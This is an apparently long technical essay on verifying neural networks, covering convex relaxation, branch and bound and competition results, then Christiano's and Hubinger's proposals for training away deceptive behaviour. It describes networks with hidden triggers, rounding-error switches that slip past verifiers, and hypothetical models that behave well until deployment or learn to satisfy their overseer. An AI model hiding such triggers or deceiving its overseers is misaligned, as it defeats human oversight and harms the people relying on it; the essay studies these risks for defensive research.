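| Domain relaxation with a proven bound | The property holds if Z covers every real state. Otherwise it holds only for inputs whose latent states lie in Z. | The result is "unknown". The bound may be loose, or the worst state may be one that no input produces. |
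| Function relaxation with local search | This proves nothing, even if the relaxed score is never too low, because the search may have missed a higher one. | Run the original network on the input. A score above τ is a genuine counterexample, and anything lower is a false alarm. |
| Function relaxation with a proven bound | The property holds if the relaxed score is never below the true score on a permitted input. | The result is "unknown". Run the original network on the worst input, if the test supplies one, and tighten the relaxation if it is a false alarm. |

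## Bounding a network's output with convex relaxations

Convex relaxation is the standard way to compute an upper bound U that meets all three conditions for a guarantee. A verifier starts from a set of inputs and works forward through the network, replacing each nonlinear step with linear inequalities that hold for every activation the network can produce from those inputs. The activations that satisfy these inequalities form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any local maximum of a linear score on a convex set is also the global maximum, so a search that can't improve the score any further has found the maximum.

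### From ranges to triangles

The first step is to fix the input set. Suppose X contains every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of x₀. A neuron in the first layer with weights w and constant b receives u = w·x + b, and the most that the pixels can move u is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. So u ranges from l to k, where

l = w·x₀ + b − ε Σ|wⱼ| and k = w·x₀ + b + ε Σ|wⱼ|.

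The neuron's output then lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(k). To compute the upper end of a range in the next layer, the verifier uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the lower end, it swaps these choices. This procedure, called interval bound propagation, takes little more computation than running the network. From the second layer on, the ranges are valid but usually too wide, because of the dependency problem described above.

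If k ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs zero, and if l ≥ 0, it passes its input through unchanged. Neither case needs any relaxation. Only the uncertain neurons, whose range includes both signs, cost any accuracy. For these the verifier replaces z = ReLU(u) with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ k(u − l)/(k − l).

On a graph of a ReLU's output z against its input u, the relaxation's constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (k, k). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the whole ReLU curve for u between l and k.

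The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound than intervals on a + b in the last section's example, s(x) = 10 · ReLU(a + b − 0.9) with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Intervals gave a + b ≤ 2 and therefore s ≤ 11, which was too loose to prove the true claim s ≤ 2. Both hidden neurons receive inputs between −1 and 1, so their triangles give a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 1.

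The outer ReLU is also uncertain and needs its own triangle, which depends on the range used for its input, v = a + b − 0.9. Interval bounds put v between −0.9 and 1.1. The upper line is then 0.55(v + 0.9) = 0.55(a + b), which is at most 0.55, so s ≤ 5.5. This bound is still too loose to prove s ≤ 2. But the first two triangles imply that v is at most 0.1. With the range from −0.9 to 0.1, the upper line becomes 0.1(v + 0.9) = 0.1(a + b), which is at most 0.1. Therefore s ≤ 1, which is the true maximum and proves the claim that s ≤ 2.

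Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, warn that loose ranges give the adversary too much "freedom" to choose activations in later layers that no input produces. They therefore use the relaxation itself to compute the ranges, one layer at a time. The verifier must bound both ends of every neuron's range before it can bound the output, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks may need millions of these smaller calculations.

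### Three ways to compute the bound

Once every uncertain neuron has its triangle, finding the highest badness score means maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A standard solver can find the exact maximum of such a linear program. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical for their purposes because it requires a separate program for every image and every wrong label, each with as many variables as the network has activations.

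Back-substitution takes much less computation. The verifier picks one line above and one line below each uncertain ReLU, then works backwards from the score. It replaces activations that raise the score with their upper lines and those that lower it with their lower lines. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it has a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box of inputs takes one line of arithmetic to compute.

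Take the earlier two-neuron network, with p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(2x − 1), x between −1 and 1, and the score p − q, whose true maximum is 0.5. The upper line for p is (x + 1)/2. Since q lowers the score, it needs a lower line, and α(2x − 1) lies on or below the ReLU for every slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting both lines gives

p − q ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = (1/2 + α) + (1/2 − 2α)x,

which is at most 1/2 + α + |1/2 − 2α|. With α = 0 the bound is 1, with α = 1 it is 3, and the best choice, α = 1/4, gives 0.75. All of these bounds are true.

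Salman and colleagues show that many published verifiers differ mainly in how they choose the lines. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use a lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly can give the lower line a different slope and get better results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ.

Wong and Kolter derived a similar calculation from the dual problem, the search for the best proof. Their dual has one free number α between 0 and 1 for each uncertain neuron. They showed that evaluating the dual takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, much like the pass that computes gradients in training. They set α to k/(k − l), the slope of the upper line, instead of searching for the best value. For q the range is −3 to 1, so α = 1/4, which is the best value in our example, though in general the rule is only a reasonable choice.

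Any permitted α gives a valid certificate, even if it is not the best one. Every inequality in the relaxation holds for all of the network's real activations. Multiplying these inequalities by non-negative weights and adding them gives another valid inequality, so a poor choice of weights can make U too high but never too low. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sums without knowing how the verifier found the weights.

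Local search on the dual is safe because every feasible dual point gives a valid bound. α-CROWN, for example, improves its slopes by gradient ascent, and if it stops early or gets stuck, the bound is looser but still valid. PGD searches over inputs rather than proofs of a bound, so if it stops early, the score it returns may be far below the maximum.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes can take the bound below the maximum of the relaxed problem, which is 0.75 for the two-neuron network.

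To measure how much this limit matters on larger networks, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best layer-by-layer relaxation exactly for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The exact solution of the relaxed problem improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's fast bound. The smallest distortion at which PGD found an attack was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest distortion that the relaxation could certify as safe.

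Some of that gap could come from attacks that PGD missed. For the adversarially trained digit classifier in the first section, however, the exact solver proved the network robust on many images that the best relaxation could not certify, and these images made up at least 27% of the test set.

The looseness comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, because even the best triangle for one neuron leaves out how that neuron's output constrains its neighbours. The bound therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) are always equal. A verifier handles the first exactly, but triangles on the second allow a value of 0.5 at x = 0. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, uses this kind of rewriting to turn stable neurons into uncertain ones, which makes the network harder to verify without changing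 its function.

### Joint relaxations and branch and bound

One way past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. In the two-neuron network, every real input satisfies p − q ≤ 0.5, which neither triangle includes. Adding this inequality would rule out the false alarm at p = 0.75 and q = 0. In a large network, it is hard to find useful joint inequalities, known as cutting planes, without solving the original problem first. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, adds cutting planes to its bounds.

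Semidefinite relaxation, another approach outside the framework of Salman and colleagues, starts by describing the ReLU exactly with the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and z(z − u) = 0. The product in the last constraint makes the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces products of variables with new variables. It requires the table of these new variables to satisfy some of the conditions that would hold if its entries were averages over an actual probability distribution. Such a table is a simple case of the pseudodistributions in Christiano's account of proof systems.

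Semidefinite relaxation can capture relations between neurons that triangles miss, but its basic form does not help with the two-neuron network. Suppose x is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, p is computed correctly from x, and q is always zero. The averages satisfy every constraint, including that q is at least 2x − 1 on average, and the score is still 0.75. Ruling this out requires further constraints, such as the one obtained by multiplying the inequality q ≥ 2x − 1 by p. Salman and colleagues also did not see how to extend the method to some other common operations, such as max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values.

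Branch and bound, the method behind the strongest current verifiers, divides the problem into cases. It picks an uncertain neuron and considers the inputs that switch it off separately from those that switch it on, so the neuron is exactly linear in each case. If U is at most τ in a case, the verifier closes that case. Otherwise it splits another neuron. The verifier has proved the property once it has closed every case.

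To prove p − q ≤ 0.6, the verifier can split on p:

- **p is off (x ≤ 0).** Here p = 0 and q is never negative, so the score is at most 0.
- **p is on (x ≥ 0).** Here p = x, and q is at least both 0 and 2x − 1. The score is therefore at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5.

A single split was enough to prove the true maximum. Splitting on q instead would not help unless the verifier recomputed the range of p in each case, because with the old range both cases would still allow p = 0.75 at x = 0.5. Much of the work on faster verifiers is therefore about which neuron to split and how to tighten the other bounds afterwards. When there are few inputs, it can be better to split the input range directly. PyRAT, the third-placed tool in 2026, does this on small problems and splits neurons in larger ReLU networks.

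Once every uncertain neuron is split, the network is linear in each case, so a linear program gives the exact answer. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks given enough time, but n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. It becomes practical when good bounds settle most cases before every uncertain neuron is split.

### Why exact verification is hard

No known method avoids this kind of explosion on every network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and SAT ReLU, the competition's benchmark of logic puzzles, illustrates why. Each of its networks has one input per true-or-false variable, one hidden neuron per clause and two more hidden neurons per variable.

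A clause such as "A or B or not C" can be written as ReLU(C − A − B), which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided each variable is 0 or 1. The term ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) enforces this for A, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

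Conversely, a claimed failure is easy to check with a linear program once someone has specified which neurons are on, so the problem is in NP.

A polynomial-time method therefore exists if and only if P = NP, which is an open question. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that exact verification needs exponential time. When Salman and colleagues say that exact verifiers run in exponential time, they are describing the algorithms available to them, not every possible algorithm.

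Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 variables.

### Training against the bound

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs that PGD finds. Wong and Kolter instead lowered an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations. They calculated this bound with a dual network that gradients can pass through, so gradient descent can adjust the original weights to lower it. Training can reduce the bound by making the classifier more robust or by tightening the relaxation, for example by leaving fewer neurons that could be either active or inactive.

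With this method they trained a digit classifier whose test error is provably below 5.8% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure applies to the test images, so the user has to run the check again for a new image. If the check succeeds, no permitted change to that image alters the label, although the label could still be wrong. If the check fails, the image may still be harmless.

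This training reduces accuracy, especially on harder tasks. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that they consider state of the art for certified robustness. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. The perturbation size is measured in brightness levels out of 255. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

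| Task and perturbation size | Network | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
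| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Classifiers trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Here, making the standard network certifiable against changes of two brightness levels lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points. Making it certifiable against changes of eight levels, which are still hard for a person to see, lowers its accuracy by a further 26 points.

The timeouts make some comparisons uncertain. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images. If all of those were robust, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, above the standard network's highest possible 72.62%, so the results do not show which network is more robust. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification time has become a major bottleneck in certified training research.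 Some newer training methods combine a bound with attacks on latent states.

### What verifiers can handle now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems on the main track. In 2026 it settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 between the two years, so the totals do not measure a year's progress. A selection of results from 2026 gives a better idea of which problems are easy and which are hard.

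| Benchmark | Networks | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | Fully connected, 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | Convolutional, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | Residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 200 |
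| Certifiably trained image classifiers | Convolutional, seven layers | 27 | 11 | 60 |
| Small vision transformers | Transformer, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised, 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 45 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 open on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The problems for the large network start with changes to a single pixel, which leave most of its neurons stable. The transformers include multiplications and other operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU. Benchmark designers also made the 100-class photograph and transformer problem sets harder by removing images that basic linear bounds could already verify.

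Splitting a problem into cases makes a large difference on some benchmarks and almost none on others. SuperSimple, which uses PGD and linear bounds but never splits, solved 149 of 150 problems on a malware benchmark but only 92 of the 186 aircraft problems. Three other tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT proved dozens of them in under three seconds. When researchers first tackled the aircraft problems, some took days and others never finished.

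The competition's version of SoundnessBench contains planted failures meant to evade PGD. SuperSimple found no counterexamples on it, and α,β-CROWN found 45. The tools differ in more than splitting, but the result shows that a strong verifier can also find failures that ordinary attacks miss.

For language models, the scale is much smaller. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds attention in GPT-2's second layer for 480 combinations of attention head, position and text sample, using five samples. It reports that CROWN gives better bounds than plain intervals on small models but worse ones on GPT-2, so a method's ranking on small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

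The competition's error counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The newcomer Agate had 955 errors in 2026, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with the AI coding tool Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108 solved problems and no recorded errors.

An absence of errors can also be misleading. The tool ACT returned "holds" on all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner, and received no penalty. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which PGD succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On a different benchmark, the organisers marked seven of ACT's results as errors. Its perfect score on the transformers could reflect better bounds or false proofs that nobody has refuted.

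### Rounding and the deployed network

In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth for violations. With the tolerance, CORA's error count rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19. α,β-CROWN had no recorded errors under either rule.

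Differences this small matter mainly for properties that barely hold. Szász and colleagues, whose networks with hidden switches appeared in the first section, showed that rounding can also be used to cause large failures. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

Three more of their networks had switches that depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. All ten verifier configurations detected the easiest switch, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. The hardest switch did not trigger in any of the eight software and hardware settings that the team tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

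Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not solve this, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can be sound in practice if it follows a deterministic deployment's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. The certificate would then apply only to that setup.

Some developers claim that their tools account for rounding. PyRAT's team said in 2025 that it maintains floating-point soundness, and the 2026 description specifies that this applies on CPUs. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

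*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the most detailed response to the problem of rounding errors. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads by more than L · ε, no change of size ε can alter the label. Murray first tested whether this check is conservative enough to absorb rounding errors. It was not, but the false certificates found for three normally trained networks involved changes of at most about two millionths. At the usual perturbation sizes, a PGD search found no false certificate for any test image.

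The result changed when an adversary could set the weights. Murray added a very large constant to the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the original certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to a colour-photograph classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

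Murray's own certifier requires a larger lead, to cover the largest change that rounding could make to the scores anywhere in the permitted region. It rejected every certificate that the tests had refuted. The extra requirement reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the colour photographs, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's proof covers fully connected networks that use standard rounding rules and activation functions that introduce no rounding. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the separate program that issues the certificates has not been formally verified.

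These results suggest that rounding is a small risk for a developer who trained the network and needs a certificate at ordinary perturbation sizes. Someone who receives the weights from an untrusted supplier cannot assume this, because the supplier could have chosen weights that exploit the difference between the network the verifier analysed and the one that runs.

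## Letting the adversary describe an input it cannot produce

A supplier who sets a network's weights does not need rounding errors to hide a failure. The weights can make the network misbehave only on an input that no tester is able to produce. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and nobody knows either of them. Suppose a model works like this:

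1. Check whether the input contains a factor of RSA-2048.
2. If it does, misbehave.
3. Otherwise, behave well.

The badness score f is 1 on any input that contains a factor of the number and 0 on every other input. Gradient search fails because f is flat. An adversary that understands the model perfectly also fails, since it knows what the input must contain but would have to factor the number to write it. A complete verifier that must support "violated" with a counterexample would have to factor it too. Adversarial training therefore leaves the model unchanged, and the model may receive its trigger years later, once somebody publishes the factors.

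Checking a factor is far easier than finding one. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Cognition posted a factor of the 260-digit number RSA-260. Finding it may have taken seven months or more, but anyone could confirm it with one division (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). An Anthropic researcher then used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 270-digit RSA-896. RSA-2048 is still out of reach for classical computers, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Rumours in November that AI had broken RSA encryption were false (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

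In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger worries that training itself could produce deceptive models, which behave well until they recognise that they have been deployed. Such a model could wait to misbehave until it detects some condition that is easier to check than to bring about, such as the year being 2030. A tester can type a false date, but fooling a model that judges the date from everything it reads would require a convincing imitation of text from 2030.

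Hubinger's other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether an input containing such a proof was possible. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has since proved the hypothesis with Claude. A model built in 2019 to behave differently once it saw a proof could have passed every test for seven years and would now encounter its trigger in ordinary text.

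### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it offer a pseudo-input, a description such as "an input that contains a factor of RSA-2048", instead of an actual input. Somebody then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. Formally, a pseudo-input α is a condition that each input x either meets or fails to meet. If α may be as specific as "exactly this text", every real input has a pseudo-input that only it meets, so the pseudo-inputs cover the original domain.

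The adversary looks for unacceptable behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and not for every wrong answer. Christiano asks that the model always behave "acceptably", and both an honest mistake and a useless reply count as acceptable. Ordinary training takes care of average performance. The hope is that also banning unacceptable behaviour would not make a hard task much harder to learn.

He sets two requirements for the descriptions:

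- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

Allowing more descriptions helps with the second requirement but can make the first impossible to meet. "An input that contains X" is reasonable to allow because it describes only the input's contents. A model with no hidden switch can be given the factors of RSA-2048 and still behave normally. Christiano rules out "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" because the failure is part of the description. Any model behaves badly on such inputs by definition, even if none exist, so no training could make a model pass.

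A stronger adversary raises more false alarms, as in Christiano's account of proof systems. When the adversary describes an input instead of producing it, the result also depends on who judges the description, because nobody can run a model on a description.

### Hubinger's penalty

In Hubinger's scheme, the judge is an overseer called Amp(M), an "amplified" version of the model M. In the simplest case, Amp(M) is a person who can consult M while working out an answer. In the first version, Amp(M) is also the adversary. It names a pseudo-input on which M is especially likely to do something unacceptable, then judges whether M would actually do so. If it judges that M would, training penalises M.

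That version needs a rule about which descriptions to forbid, and it treats a far-fetched situation like a likely one. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities. For an input x drawn from those that M will meet in deployment,

penalty(M) = P(α(x)) · P(M is unacceptable on x | α(x)),

where α is the pseudo-input the adversary chose and Amp(M) estimates both factors. The description about killing everyone no longer has to be banned. Its second factor is always 1, but for a good model its first factor is close to zero.

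A probability has no obvious meaning for a logical fact, such as whether a given number divides RSA-2048. Hubinger therefore suggests having Amp(M) price a bet. To estimate the probability of A given B, Amp(M) would output its break-even price for a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the price in full if B is false.

If Amp(M) estimates both factors correctly, their product is the probability that an input fits α and also makes M misbehave. This cannot exceed the total probability of misbehaviour, so each pseudo-input gives a lower bound, just as each image found by PGD does. Suppose a model has fifty triggers, each appearing in one in 10,000 deployment inputs and no two appearing together, so that it misbehaves on 0.5% of inputs. An adversary that can describe only one trigger at a time gets a penalty of 0.01%. If the developer's limit is 0.1%, the model passes even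 though its true failure rate is five times the limit.

The description "an input that contains any of the fifty triggers" would give the right figure. For the estimate to be exact, the best description only has to include all the failures, as a reader of Hubinger's essay pointed out. Hubinger had written that some description must pick out the failing inputs and no others. Even "any input at all" would do, but the overseer would then have to estimate the model's failure rate without the adversary's help. Hubinger accepts that a vague description moves the work to the overseer without reducing it.

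Multiplying by the probability of α also makes the penalty small for rare triggers. If one deployment input in ten million contained a factor of RSA-2048, the penalty would be at most 0.00001%, yet a service that handled a billion prompts a day would receive such an input a hundred times a day. Hubinger offers a variant that instead uses the probability that at least one deployment input fits α. Somebody will probably factor RSA-2048 one day, so that probability could be close to 1.

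### Four conditions and what they replace

Suppose for now that the overseer itself behaves acceptably. Hubinger lists four conditions under which it could supervise another model, with ε as the highest tolerable probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment:

1. If the overseer thinks the probability is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's probability is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
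3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. There is a good model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can be confident is below ε.

Condition 2 serves as the coverage requirement. It requires each bad model to have a describable failure in the set, but the set need not contain every real input. It also partly rules out understatement, because the overseer must recognise the failure when the adversary describes it.

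Conditions 2 and 3 could provide the upper bound. If both hold, a bad model cannot get a low penalty, because the adversary would have found a description that convinced the overseer. The weak point is condition 3, which assumes that the adversary's search succeeds. A convex verifier does not need this assumption, since its bound is valid however badly it searches for weights. A developer could instead rely on condition 1 and ask the overseer directly for the total probability of misbehaviour. The bound would then be only as reliable as the overseer's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens.

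The guarantee would still hold without condition 4, but it would be useless. An overseer that distrusted every model would meet condition 1, just as a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. Hubinger considers condition 4 the most critical. The overseer should be in doubt by default, so a bad model only has to leave it in doubt, whereas a good model has to give it grounds for confidence.

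Clean test results are not sufficient grounds. Suppose a model fails at random with the same unknown probability at every step, and the overseer starts with no opinion about what that probability is (a uniform prior). After n steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is

m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and 99% over the next hundred million. This calculation assumes that deployment inputs resemble the test inputs. The model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 breaks that assumption, so its clean test record is no evidence of how it will behave when the factors appear.

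The overseer also cannot sample inputs that contain the factors to see what M does with them. Hubinger replies that the overseer only has to judge whether M would be unacceptable on such inputs. It can ignore any condition that M cannot test, because that condition should not affect M's behaviour. Since Amp(M) is built from M, it should have information about the conditions M can test.

All this requires the overseer to inspect the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that Amp(M) would have to know more about M than M does, and acknowledges that nobody has a mechanistic account of what that would involve. He suggests, as one option, training a model that keeps its knowledge of the world, search procedure and objective in separate parts, and then inspecting the objective. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was somewhat sceptical, because many kinds of intelligent processing may not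 divide up like that. Hubinger thinks the whole approach is unlikely to work if no suitable transparency method exists.

The assumption that the overseer is acceptable may fail, because an overseer made by amplifying a bad model may be bad too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests letting an older, trusted version of the model oversee the newer ones. If a model needs at least r training steps before it can deceive the older version, the older version checks the newer ones before r steps have passed. If it finds bad behaviour, it narrows down where the behaviour began and restarts training from just before that point. A binary search through 1,000 saved versions takes about ten checks, if the bad behaviour persists once it appears. The developer still needs to know r, and overestimating it would allow the deception the schedule is meant to prevent.

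Nobody can recheck an overseer's probability estimate the way they can recheck a convex certificate.

### Objections and replies

With pseudo-inputs, the adversary doesn't have to factor a number, but it still has to think of the right description. A critic of the essay argued that this may remain much harder than the model's task, because the model only has to recognise a situation when it arises and may not know in advance that the situation would make it misbehave. The critic added that a model that plans to misbehave under some condition has already thought of that condition, so good enough transparency tools might make the adversary's job easier.

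That answer leaves out suboptimality alignment, which Hubinger raised when the two discussed the objection. This is his term for a model that behaves well only because it has not thought hard enough or learned enough. Such a model has no plan for the adversary to find, and the overseer would have to predict what it would do with more time or information. An adversary that changes the model's internal activations might produce the bad behaviour without naming a trigger, but it would then be unclear whether any real input could produce that behaviour.

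The adversary may also describe an input that doesn't exist. For example, a model might misbehave on any text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such a text to exist but have no proof. A developer who required proof that a trigger can occur would have to approve this model, and in 2019 would also have had to approve the model waiting for the Riemann hypothesis. With Hubinger's probabilities, the overseer can avoid this problem by giving an unproven trigger a small weight, although how small is again a matter of judgement.

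Training against the overseer also creates a risk that the model will learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming acceptable. Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns. He hopes to reduce it to ordinary overfitting by catching models before they become deceptive, when they merely fit the training signal too closely. Christiano is more cautious, because repeated selection with transparency tools might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thinks a developer who is at all unsure of the tools should treat even one potential catastrophe they reveal as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

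The probabilities in the penalty also depend on the training they are supposed to guide, because a deployed model can affect the inputs it later receives. Suppose the adversary names a dangerous situation and training removes the model's tendency to bring it about. The situation is now less likely in deployment, so the adversary stops naming it, and the tendency can return. The critic who raised this was unsure whether the process would stabilize. One possible fix is to ask what would happen if training stopped and the developer deployed the model now, though this hypothetical may be harder to assess than a forecast. In discussion, Hubinger said he preferred to skip pseudo-inputs and inspect the model directly for some property, such as caring only about the immediate task.

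Shah raised broader doubts in reply to Christiano's 2018 post. Shah thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every way a system could fail, but that it would be very hard to *know* that it had. Christiano's replies did not address this. A search over descriptions that finds no failures may still have missed some, just as a search over images may.

Shah also thought the missing specification would probably rule out verification. One of Christiano's ideas was to use a slow, trusted model as the specification and verify that a fast model agrees with it. Shah objected that verifiers usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only make verification take somewhat more compute.

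Shah then restated the worry, saying he suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano replied that this is not clear when the property is easy and the task is hard. A property is easy if a random model has it, or if every model has a close neighbour that does. Shah agreed that the extra queries were therefore not a clear obstacle. They did not settle whether properties such as "never deceives the user" are easy in this way.

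Shah expected transparency tools to add safety but not guarantee it, since nobody could be sure that they show every failure. Shah also read Christiano as assuming that models do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he was making a weaker claim, that a competent betrayal needs the model's intelligence, and training can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. An overseer could therefore look for that part while the model runs on ordinary inputs. Shah accepted the clarification. The argument does not help against a supplier who writes a trigger into the weights by hand, because gradient descent did not produce that part of the network.

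### Estimating failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now pursues an alternative to both adversarial search and worst-case proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher there, describes the plan to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Calculating the estimate would not require any input on which the model fails.

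ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic" but has no exact definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this rule with a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and the results add up to 40. The usual estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the other numbers resemble the sample. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help predict another's. The expected total for the unchecked numbers is then zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is close to zero, but mathematicians have proved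 only the first half of the presumption, and an estimator that starts from a false presumption can be badly wrong.

In 2025, ARC reorganised its work around outperforming random sampling, as described in *Competing with sampling*. The paper's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team had earlier found that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling, and then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

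The clearest success so far is for plain layered networks with random weights. Starting from the input distribution, the method calculates the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Interval bound propagation also works layer by layer, but it calculates ranges that contain every value the activations can actually take. ARC's statistics are approximate, so the final estimate may be too low. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the method needs substantially less computation than random sampling on wide networks. However, these networks are untrained, and a hidden trigger would be introduced by training. ARC has started a public contest to improve the algorithms.

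Assuming that features are independent makes the rate of rare failures easy to estimate, but the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves only when five internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the model fails on one input in ten billion. Sampling would need about ten billion runs to find one failure, while the estimate takes four multiplications. But if one phrase switches on all five features, the model fails on one input in 100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 100 million.

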